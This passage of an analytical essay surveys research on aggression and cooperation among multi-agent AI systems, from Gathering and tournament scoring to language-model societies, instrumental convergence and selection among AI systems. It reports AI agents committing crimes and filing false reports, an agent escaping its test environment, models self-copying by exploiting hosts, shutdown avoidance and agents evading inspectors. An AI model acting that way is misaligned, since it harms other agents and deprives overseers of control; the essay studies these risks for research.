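| Scoring | Prizes depend on apples collected, not on finishing first | The rival's loss is no longer a gain in itself |
| Enforceable agreements | A player who tags another must compensate it | The gain from the attack goes to the victim |

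Supply is often the hardest of these to change, because scarcity is usually why the agents are competing. Taking away an action is the surest method, but it stops only that action, and an agent without a beam may still be able to block a path. The action may also have good uses. In Harvest, fines from a single envious agent made the apples last.

### Prizes for rank

Scoring can give players a reason to attack even when the game itself does not. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University explains how this happens in tournaments where people submit strategies for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and every strategy plays every other. Organisers usually reward whoever comes top.

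Suppose a player has 100 points, its closest rival has 101, and the player can give up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 5. If the organisers pay a dollar per point, the player loses a dollar by attacking and gains nothing. If only first place wins a prize, the attack wins it for the player, 99 points to 96. Oesterheld calls this incentive spiteful because the player benefits only through the other's loss.

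If Gathering also rewarded only the agent with the most apples, each agent would benefit from removing its rival even when apples were plentiful, because the rival's count would stop rising. Newspaper reports of agents afraid of losing fit this version better than the one DeepMind ran.

The incentive to hurt rivals matters more in some tournaments than in others. With two entrants, lowering the rival's score by a point helps as much as gaining one. With many entrants, hurting a random opponent seldom affects who wins, unless a few frontrunners can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up many points, and that it could be larger in more complex games.

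Paying in proportion to points would solve the problem, but it is impractical. It would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee to offset this might fall under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers can't distribute in proportion to points.

To remove the incentive for spite, Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants at random into two groups. Strategies in Group A play only against strategies in Group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. If the rival with 101 points is in the player's own group, the two never meet, so the player can't hurt it. If the rival is in the other group, hurting it loses the player a point without improving the player's rank. But the remedy does not affect attacks that gain points directly. In Gathering, an agent that removes an opponent belonging to the other group still gets more apples, which improve its rank.

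Splitting the entrants also makes the results less precise. With 40 entrants, each strategy faces 20 opponents after an even split, rather than 39 in a full tournament. (Oesterheld gives 19 instead of 20.) If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a different winner, and if that ranking brings prestige, entrants again benefit from spite. Organisers could publish only how far each strategy finished behind the best in its group, but if both groups contain the same simple strategy, such as one that always defects, readers can use it to compare the groups. Publishing only the ranks reveals less, but it also hides whether second place was close and makes risky strategies more attractive.

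Oesterheld compares his remedy to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. If winners paid their own bids, everyone would have a reason to bid less than the item was worth to them. Charging the second-highest bid removes that reason, but the seller can no longer base the price on what the winner was willing to pay.

### Contracts that move reward between agents

Agents can also agree to change how their actions are rewarded, provided something enforces the agreement. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to Markov games. A contract moves reward between agents depending on the state of the game and the agents' actions, and the transfers always sum to zero. One agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, and the agents can still take any action.

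Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table shows one player's payoff.

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

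The contract changes each player's best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Selfish players have a reason to sign because they expect −2 each without the contract and −1 each with it.

A contract has an advantage over a fine because the victim receives what the offender pays. In the earlier apple-field example, paying the victim four points for each tag would deter the attack just as well as a four-point penalty. The fining beam in Harvest took points from its target but gave them to nobody. A contract can also change a game's Nash equilibria, because it commits the agents before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that letting agents voluntarily give reward away cannot do this.

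They proved that if agents can see the full state of the game and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state the game might reach, which rules out empty threats. In the proof, the other agents veto any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposing agent can get at most the best possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. The proposer does best by offering a contract that reaches this limit, which is possible only if everyone acts to maximise the total.

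This also means the proposer takes the entire gain. In the example above, the best total is −2, and the other player would get −2 without a contract. The proposer can therefore demand a payment of 1 on signing and end up with 0, while the other player still gets −2. Capping the payments would make the result fairer but could reduce the total. Letting several agents propose does not reliably help, because the guarantee then fails.

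Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby had to give points to the rest of the group. In Cleanup, the others gave an agent points for each piece of waste it removed. In a third game, cars blocked an ambulance that lost 100 points for every step of delay, and the ambulance could give them points to let it through. Ordinary learning worked well in the simpler games but did badly in the larger versions of Cleanup. They got better results by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that the agents learned what each contract was worth, and only then training them to propose and accept contracts.

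With this method, total reward in the three moving games at least matched that of a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in Harvest with two agents. There, the agents had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma. This is strong evidence that selfish learners can share a resource when contracts are available. However, the researchers designed the possible contracts for each game by hand, which required them to know which behaviour was harmful. They also disabled the punishment beam in Harvest, so the result there concerns overeating and not attacks.

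### Payments, boycotts and taxes

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues designed agents to learn for themselves which behaviour to reward in others. Each agent has a second neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give them. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble training this network because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it in steps. The agents play, the recipients update their policies using the rewards they were given, and everyone plays again. Each giver then adjusts the rewards it gives to increase its own reward from the game in the second round, minus a penalty for what it gave away.

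Researchers used the game Escape Room to test agents that can reward each other. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door that opens only while others pull a lever. It loses 1 point for changing position, so selfish agents have no reason to help, and their total reward was negative. Agents that learned to reward each other came close to the best possible totals, 9 points with two players and 8 with three. In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded it. The pair earned more than agents with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues introduced.

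Payments can also help an agent exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the paying agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both agents could pay. Recipients in these experiments could not refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from misusing payments.

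A boycott works in the opposite direction, by making bad conduct unprofitable. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered agents that no central authority can punish. A detector identifies the rule-breakers, and the agents that follow the rules then maximise

r′ = r − B·(average reward of the detected rule-breakers)

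where B sets the strength of the boycott. In the main test, five agents harvested apples under a rule against taking more than three at a time, and one agent took up to five.

| Strength of boycott (B) | Apples per rule-follower | Apples for the rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

An agent in a group where everyone obeyed the rule collected 984.7. Breaking the rule therefore left an agent better off at B = 0.5 but not at B = 1, and the stronger boycott reduced the others' harvest by about 3 per cent. In a second experiment, where the rule-breaker was also the most capable agent, removing the advantage required B = 1.5. Sun and colleagues assumed throughout that at least 80 per cent of the agents follow the rules, and the boycott also requires those agents to accept a lower harvest to reduce the rule-breaker's.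 The boycott changes the environment only for the rule-breaker, while changing everyone else's reward in a way that resembles the envy term in Harvest.

A tax is less wasteful if somebody has the power to collect it. Economists call a charge equal to the harm an action does to others a Pigovian tax. In the apple field, the victim of a long removal loses as much as the attacker gains, so the tax would cancel the gain and leave the attacker with only the loss from aiming. *LOPT* (2023) applies this idea to sequential social dilemmas, using a learned tax. It belongs to a wider body of work, described in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), in which a learning agent acts as an outside planner and searches for rules that improve the collective result. The same paper warns that researchers mostly judge such rules by performance,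 while the principles behind them may remain hard to interpret.

### Institutions among language-model agents

Learning agents take millions of steps to adapt to new incentives, but a language model can respond as soon as someone explains the rules to it, so researchers can test the same models under several institutions. Tewolde and colleagues compared four. Depending on the institution, players met the same opponent repeatedly, met new opponents whose past behaviour they could look up, could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or could agree on payments by contract. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

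| Institution in *CoopEval* | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past opponents too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, fuller reputation records, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. More information about reputation made results slightly worse. Contracts also divided the gains unequally. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

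Contracts did much worse in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), which simulated a marketplace of 18 agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade, and either side could cheat by taking the goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 "trolls" that always cheated. They compared eight conditions by the total benefit to an average honest agent. Mediation scored highest at 1,556, followed by letting agents choose their trading partners (1,352), an automatic regulator (1,288), communication alone (1,209), contracts (1,130), public reputation (1,105), a complaints court (852), and sanctions (685).

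The mediator succeeded because it made cheating impossible whenever both sides used it, and using it was free. Contracts needed a separate proposal, review and signature. Agents rejected about 30 per cent of the proposed contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21.3 per cent of those that came due, even though a breach carried a 6-point penalty. With contracts, trade fell to less than a quarter of its level under communication alone.

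The sanctions let an agent spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen say the sanctions failed because agents left the punishing to others, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the market should have earned about as much as it did with communication alone, but in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived, it earned 189 compared with 318. Perhaps honest agents punished each other, or the threat of punishment discouraged trade. Chance may also have contributed, since each condition was run only once. In a later test of mediation, a simple attempt at sabotage appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, which is a reason to be cautious about differences of that size.

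The form of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of red and blue squares. Each agent had chips of only one colour to pay for its moves, so it often needed the other's help. Across six models, agents broke 32 per cent of their ordinary promises to pay for each other's squares. When a program enforced the contracts, the average joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished 79 per cent of the time with these contracts, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

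When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, the rate on those boards fell to 46 per cent, worse than with no contract. The agreements covered about as many squares as the programmed ones, but not quite enough to reach the goal. Players still needed more trades but made fewer of them, often citing the contract as a reason to refuse.

Evidence on sanctions is mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models contributing to a common fund could join a group whose members were able to punish or reward each other. Nearly all instances of some models joined and cooperated, but cooperation among instances of other models collapsed. Ng and Shen report that traditional models in the study contributed 69 to 94 per cent, while reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 per cent.

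Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran the experiment closest to aggression in the sense of Gathering, reported in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They put ten agents running on xAI's model Grok in a simulated town where agents could work, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. In one study they compared four conditions over five runs each. With no enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. They committed 267 when agents could report crimes and proven offenders were sanctioned, and 260 when a signed record made every valid report provable. They committed none when the software blocked crimes.

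That zero was guaranteed by design, so the failed attempts are more informative. The software refused 37 crimes, 36 of them attempted by one agent, Anchor. Anchor's written profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it committed about 90 per cent of the crimes in the whole study. Among the other nine agents, crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with sanctions and 9 with certain proof. Sanctions may have deterred agents with little reason to offend, but they did not stop the one agent instructed to create conflict.

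Anchor's victims could report it only at the police station and seldom did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let agents report from anywhere, and there were fewer crimes when proof was certain in four of five pairs of runs. The main offender received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them. A Gathering agent gradually learns to stop attacking when attacks no longer earn reward. A sanction does not retrain a language model. It can affect behaviour only if the model takes account of it when choosing its next action, but removing the harmful action works for both kinds of agent.

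### Who controls the environment

Designers seldom control where an agent will operate. The trading firm from the earlier example does not, and a company that releases a general-purpose agent may not even know which markets or websites the agent will enter. Such designers may only be able to change the reward.

The reply is that somebody usually does control the setting, but not the agents' rewards. An exchange can change its fees, forbid certain orders or require traders to deposit money, but it can't inspect every trader's reward function. Hyland-Wood and colleagues make the same point about agents from different organisations, since no organisation can rely on the safeguards inside another's agents. Where nobody designs the setting, agents can set up contracts and boycotts themselves, but a contract needs something to enforce it and a boycott needs a cooperative majority. An agent on the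 open internet may find neither, so the objection still holds there.

### When agents game the rules

The other common objection is that agents will exploit whatever mechanism a designer introduces. Several of the experiments support it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a version of the town that allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run the agents used up the allowance for intimidation and then turned to punching. Ng and Shen rewrote their trolls' instructions six times. The most effective version took real trades from the public record and added false claims about the traders' motives, which honest agents had no way to check. Together with many bogus offers, these claims reduced honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent.

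Whoever runs the mechanism may cheat as well. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town. An honest host prevented all crime. A dishonest host allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing reports, but none proposed expelling any of the dishonest host's agents.

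Defenders of redesign reply that harm penalties have the same weakness, as when agents steered away from violence turned to deception. They add that some mechanisms are much harder to exploit than others. The market with a mediator never collapsed under the trolls' attacks. When every organisation in the town checked a shared record for itself, the dishonest host's tricks produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested and gave the agents no way to attack it. The system also can't determine whether a message is misleading, so it stops only harms that someone has written a rule against.

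Huang and colleagues proved that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism fully closes the gap between what selfish agents achieve and what would be best for the group, but agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it. Ng and Shen cite this proof and suggest combining their mediator with such agents, though they have not yet tested this.

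## The view that aggression is the default under competition

On the third view, capable learners that compete will tend to attack each other even if nobody has made a mistake in the reward or the environment, so peace needs explaining more than aggression does. People who propose harm penalties or redesigned incentives assume that there is such a mistake and that someone can correct it.

People who call aggression the default can mean different things. They may mean that agents learn to attack before they learn to get along. They may mean that agents attack once none of them can gain by changing its behaviour. Or they may mean that aggressive agents displace peaceful ones, because owners copy the agents that win. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, two agents might gather apples peacefully at first and fight later. Or they might never learn to fight,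 and still be replaced by a rival firm's aggressive agents.

### What agents learn first

In Gathering, agents learn to collect apples before they learn to attack. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but an attack requires two hits on a moving target and brings in extra apples only later. Leibo and colleagues therefore call cooperation the easier-to-learn "default" in this game. Agents do fire in about one step out of eight at the very start of training, but these shots are accidental. Later changes in the rate of fire were almost always increases, which fits this account.

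Wolfpack, the other game in the 2017 study, gave the opposite result. Two wolf agents chase a prey agent. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. Agents found two ways to hunt together. They met first and then chased the prey, or one found the prey and waited for the other. Agents learn to hunt alone more easily because a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while both of these methods take coordination.

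Hunting alone counts as defection in Wolfpack, but it isn't aggression, because a lone hunter leaves its partner without a reward but doesn't disable the partner or drive it off. Wolfpack is therefore evidence about how agents learn selfish behaviour in general, and only Gathering has attacks.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
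|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| Less discounting of future rewards | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because extra capacity helped agents learn the harder skill, which was aggressive in one game and cooperative in the other. Aiming at a rival takes a larger network than picking up apples, and coordinating a hunt takes a larger network than chasing prey alone. This counts against the view that more capable agents are generally more aggressive, and equally against the view that they are generally more cooperative.

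In the earlier apple-field example from Gathering, a long removal brings the attacker five extra apples over a hundred steps. Their value at the moment of the tag depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth about three apples. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth only about 0.4, less than the half apple the attacker gives up while aiming, so an impatient agent does better to keep gathering.

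Stored experience matters because a deep Q-network learns from random samples of a store of recent steps. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million steps. A larger store contains more examples of how the other agent behaves. They suggest that this helps agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than it helps them aim. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

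Which behaviour comes first therefore depends on the task. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a narrow corridor, where cooperating may mean learning to stand aside and defecting may mean learning to block the way. These results are not evidence that agents generally start out aggressive. But designers have reason to be cautious, because if attacking is the harder skill, peaceful behaviour early in training or in a small network may only mean that the agent hasn't yet learned to attack.

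### Hawks, doves and stable play

Learning agents might still end up aggressive. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price studied the similar question of why animals of the same species so often settle disputes with displays and seldom fight to the death. Their approach, evolutionary game theory, is a way to work out which mixtures of behaviour can last when successful behaviour becomes more common. Its best-known model is the Hawk–Dove game.

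Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove displays its strength but retreats if attacked. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or get hurt, and when two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize. The table shows the average payoff to the animal in each row.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
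|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

hawk: p·(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)·V

dove: (1 − p)·V/2

When the prize, V, is smaller than the loss from injury, C, hawks and doves have equal average payoffs if the share of hawks, p, is V/C. With a prize of 2 and a loss of 6, the stable share of hawks is therefore one third. If half the population were hawks, they would average 0 and doves 0.5, so hawks would become rarer. If only a tenth were hawks, they would average 1.6 and doves 0.9, so hawks would spread. The same mixture can arise if every animal plays hawk a third of the time.

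Some aggression persists in this population, where one meeting in nine is a fight between two hawks. Everybody averages two thirds of a point per meeting, less than the 1 point they would average if all were doves. But an all-dove population can't last, because a single hawk in it would collect 2 points at every meeting.

If the value of the prize (V) is greater than the harm from injury (C), everyone ends up a hawk. With V = 6 and C = 2, a hawk gets 2 against a hawk and 6 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 and 3 against the same opponents. These are the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, as are most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. Using the beam in that game takes only time. An agent that risked lasting damage in every exchange of fire would be more like Maynard Smith's animals.

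Hawk–Dove also has a peaceful solution if the players can tell their positions apart. Maynard Smith later studied a strategy he called Bourgeois, which fights when it reached the prize first and gives way when it arrived second. Suppose each player is first half the time. With V = 2 and C = 6, two Bourgeois players average 1 and never fight. A hawk that joins them wins 2 when it arrives first and averages −2 when it arrives second, for an overall average of 0. A dove averages 0.5. Both averages are below 1, so neither strategy can spread. The convention needs no enforcement beyond the players' willingness to fight over what they already hold. Gallego's models wrote programs that used a similar convention, dividing the Gathering field into territories.

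Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, apply the model to relations between humans and AI, and likewise predict a mixture of strategies that depends on the cost of conflict. But the basic model assumes that agents meet at random, follow one of two fixed strategies and have no memory. Repeated play and contracts change the game, and they greatly increased cooperation among the language models in *CoopEval*, so the one-third figure is not a forecast for any actual set of agents. The model does show that competition alone doesn't determine how much fighting is stable, because costs and conventions matter as much as the prize.

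### Power as a means to other goals

Another argument that competent agents end up aggressive starts with a single agent. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, whatever their goals. An agent usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more energy, money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, even if it was built only to play chess. Researchers now call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

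Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present by default unless designers explicitly counteract them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, from a discussion forum on AI risk, mentions an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and which would therefore have no reason to take a rival's apples.

Under Omohundro's argument, agents have a reason to compete for the same resources, but not always a reason to fight over them. Trading may take fewer resources than fighting, and an attack may provoke retaliation. In Hawk–Dove terms, Omohundro explains why the prize has value to almost every agent, but doesn't show that this value is greater than the harm from being injured in a fight.

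Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence in 2021. They measured an agent's power in a given position by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where it must stay. The right door lets it choose between staying in room B and staying in room C. Three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. In four of them, the largest reward is in B or C, so a patient agent should go right. If the right door led to nine rooms instead of two, going right would be best for nine tenths of the assignments.

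The theorem covers more complicated environments with the same kind of symmetry, in which one choice leaves the agent every outcome that another choice would, and more. Being switched off resembles room A because it leaves only one outcome, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids being switched off.

Several of this result's assumptions may not hold for trained agents. Turner and colleagues considered fully observable environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules. "Most" means most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. The theorem also describes optimal policies, but a neural network learns whatever behaviour training reinforces, which may be far from optimal. When several networks learn together, they keep changing each other's environment.

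The link to aggression is weaker still. An agent keeps more options open if nobody can remove it, so the theorem supports self-protection. It supports attacking a rival only if the attack opens up more outcomes than it closes off. Destroying a rival that blocks the way makes new outcomes possible, but it also permanently rules out every outcome that includes the rival.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects instrumental convergence more broadly. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he notes that chess computers have become far better than human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board and so has no way to act on a reason to acquire anything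 outside the game.

A later essay by Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets that people give to programs. He points out that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. One reader replied with an incident in which a system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader argued that an agent can do this without malice or ego, simply by being very good at pursuing its task. Tagging in Gathering has the same explanation. Boudry may well be right that current systems have no inner drive to dominate, but an agent can do harm without one if something is in the way of its task.

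### Selection among AI systems

Selection can make a population more aggressive even if no individual agent changes. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Jiminy Cricket study, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems and favour selfish ones. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before criticising it. The argument uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some types must leave more offspring than others. AI systems meet all three if developers build new systems from older ones and copy the designs that do best. Selection in nature tends to produce selfish behaviour, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or where helpers can expect help in return.

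An agent with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so the second agent will sometimes earn more, and competitive pressure will lead other companies to copy it. Hendrycks was mainly concerned with how AI systems would treat people. He thought reciprocity and kinship might help AI systems cooperate with one another, but he also feared that evolution could leave them in permanent conflict.

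Selection can make aggression common even if aggressive agents have only a small advantage. Suppose owners copy aggressive agents 5 per cent more often than peaceful ones in each round. If one agent in a hundred is aggressive at the start, half will be aggressive after about 94 rounds. But if inspectors also discard 5 per cent of the aggressive agents in each round, this slightly more than cancels the advantage, and aggression declines.

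Boudry and Friederich mainly object that humans are doing the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as much as to wild wolves, yet breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce its own successor. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since selection favours whatever traits the breeder wants. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

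They accept Hendrycks's conclusion if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Computer programs have already done this on a small scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Although nobody programmed a goal, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and used what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats later invaded them.

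Tierra is one of the main examples in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to The Brighter Side of News, they regard selfish behaviour as the default in an ecosystem. They consider a breeder scenario less dangerous but don't trust it to last. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for size, traits that didn't affect the farmers' control. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive people and escape, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

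Imperfect control also selects for agents that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the example above, if some aggressive agents can hide from the inspectors, those agents keep their full 5 per cent advantage and eventually take over. The average detection rate would look adequate for a long time before they did.

Boudry replies that humans are still breeding AI even when many people select for different traits. Users who select AI for engagement or for attacks may cause harm, but they are choosing those traits, as tobacco companies chose to make cigarettes addictive. He also examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents that Müller and colleagues consider a step towards an ecosystem, and found that tests set by humans largely determine which agents produce offspring. He argues that deception makes a model less likely to survive, because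 laboratories retrain models that show it.

This last argument works only for deception that somebody notices. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the related point that evaluators can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dog could not recognise a test and behave differently during it.

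Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but the experiments show that one obstacle to AI evolving like the programs in Tierra is gone. Boudry thinks some self-copying AI will probably escape human control eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down the AI that escapes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

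The two sides therefore agree about what happens when nobody controls copying, but disagree about how close that situation is. Even in an ecosystem, selection favours whatever gets an agent copied, which need not be aggression. In *CoopEval*'s selection test, the same pressure worked for or against cooperation, depending on whether the models could make contracts. Any general claim that selection favours aggression has to specify what the agents are competing for and who decides which ones to copy.

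### Where spite could come from

All the aggression described so far has been a means to something else, such as apples, safety or more copies. An agent can also be aggressive out of spite, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) as an intrinsic motive to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. This includes revenge for its own sake and hostility towards a particular group. The three work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause extreme suffering.

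A spiteful agent can gain from fights that a selfish agent would avoid. Suppose two agents can split ten apples evenly, or fight and end up with three for the stronger and one for the weaker. A selfish agent prefers five apples to three, so it splits them. If the stronger agent subtracts s points for each apple its rival gets, the split is worth 5 − 5s and the fight is worth 3 − s, so it fights when s is above one half. Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite.

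Spite could serve as a commitment. If one agent proposes how to divide ten points and the other can accept or destroy them all, a selfish responder accepts a single point. A vengeful responder that rejects anything below four will get four, provided that the proposer knows it is vengeful. Otherwise the proposer may offer one, and both get nothing. Training in games like Hawk–Dove, where a tougher player makes the other back down, could therefore select for spite, but only if the other agents can detect it. Macé and colleagues doubt that they would be able to. They raise this doubt to argue that making an AI less spiteful wouldn't leave it much easier to exploit, but the doubt also makes this origin of spite less likely.

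Harming others can also be a direct way to succeed. If training keeps only the agent with the highest score, an agent gains by lowering its rivals' scores, as it would in a tournament with prizes for rank. The agent might then acquire a general motive to harm, but it might equally learn to harm others only when rank is at stake, and the two would look the same in training. Selecting agents by their absolute scores would remove this pressure, so in this case the aggression comes from the scoring rule rather than from competition itself.

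Agents that learn from people may pick up human spite. People often retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them, and a model that imitates them could learn revenge as a goal. But Macé and colleagues point out that a general wish to do serious harm to others, whatever they have done, is rare in humans. Revenge and hostility towards outsiders are much more common. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, so even records of ordinary bargaining could teach an agent to treat others as opponents. Boudry would call much of this only apparent malice, produced by models that continue the kind of story they have been given. His distinction matters for understanding the model, but the behaviour can harm other agents either way.

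Finally, agents may carry a motive that was useful in training into situations where it doesn't fit. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. While they all cooperate, none of them carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents might then punish trivial or accidental offences in other settings. This could happen, but the argument provides no estimate of how often. Training that generalises badly could also make an agent too forgiving.

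None of the four gives much reason to expect spite wherever agents compete. Each depends on a particular kind of game, scoring rule or training data, and Macé and colleagues suggest corresponding changes, such as replacing zero-sum games and filtering out vengeful examples. They are not confident that these changes would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong in other ways. They also would not want to remove all punishment, because agents that never retaliate are easy to exploit. Developers would therefore need a test that separates spite from justified punishment, which Macé and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

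## Whether reward and environment can be told apart

A Markov game, the formal model of these systems, includes each agent's reward function in the description of the game rather than in the agent. A designer can change the reward without changing the environment, or the reverse, but the people describing a system decide whether a given penalty belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. Blaming aggression on either one assumes that they are separate causes.

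### A penalty and a fine of the same size

Suppose an agent loses six points whenever it tags its rival. The designer could write this loss into the agent's reward function as a harm penalty, or the game could deduct it from the agent's score as a fine. Either way, the agent receives −6 at the moment of the tag.

A Q-learning update depends only on the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. If all four are the same under the penalty and the fine, the estimates change by the same amount. The agent then chooses its next action with the same probabilities, and this repeats at every later step, so the penalty and the fine give it the same learning problem.

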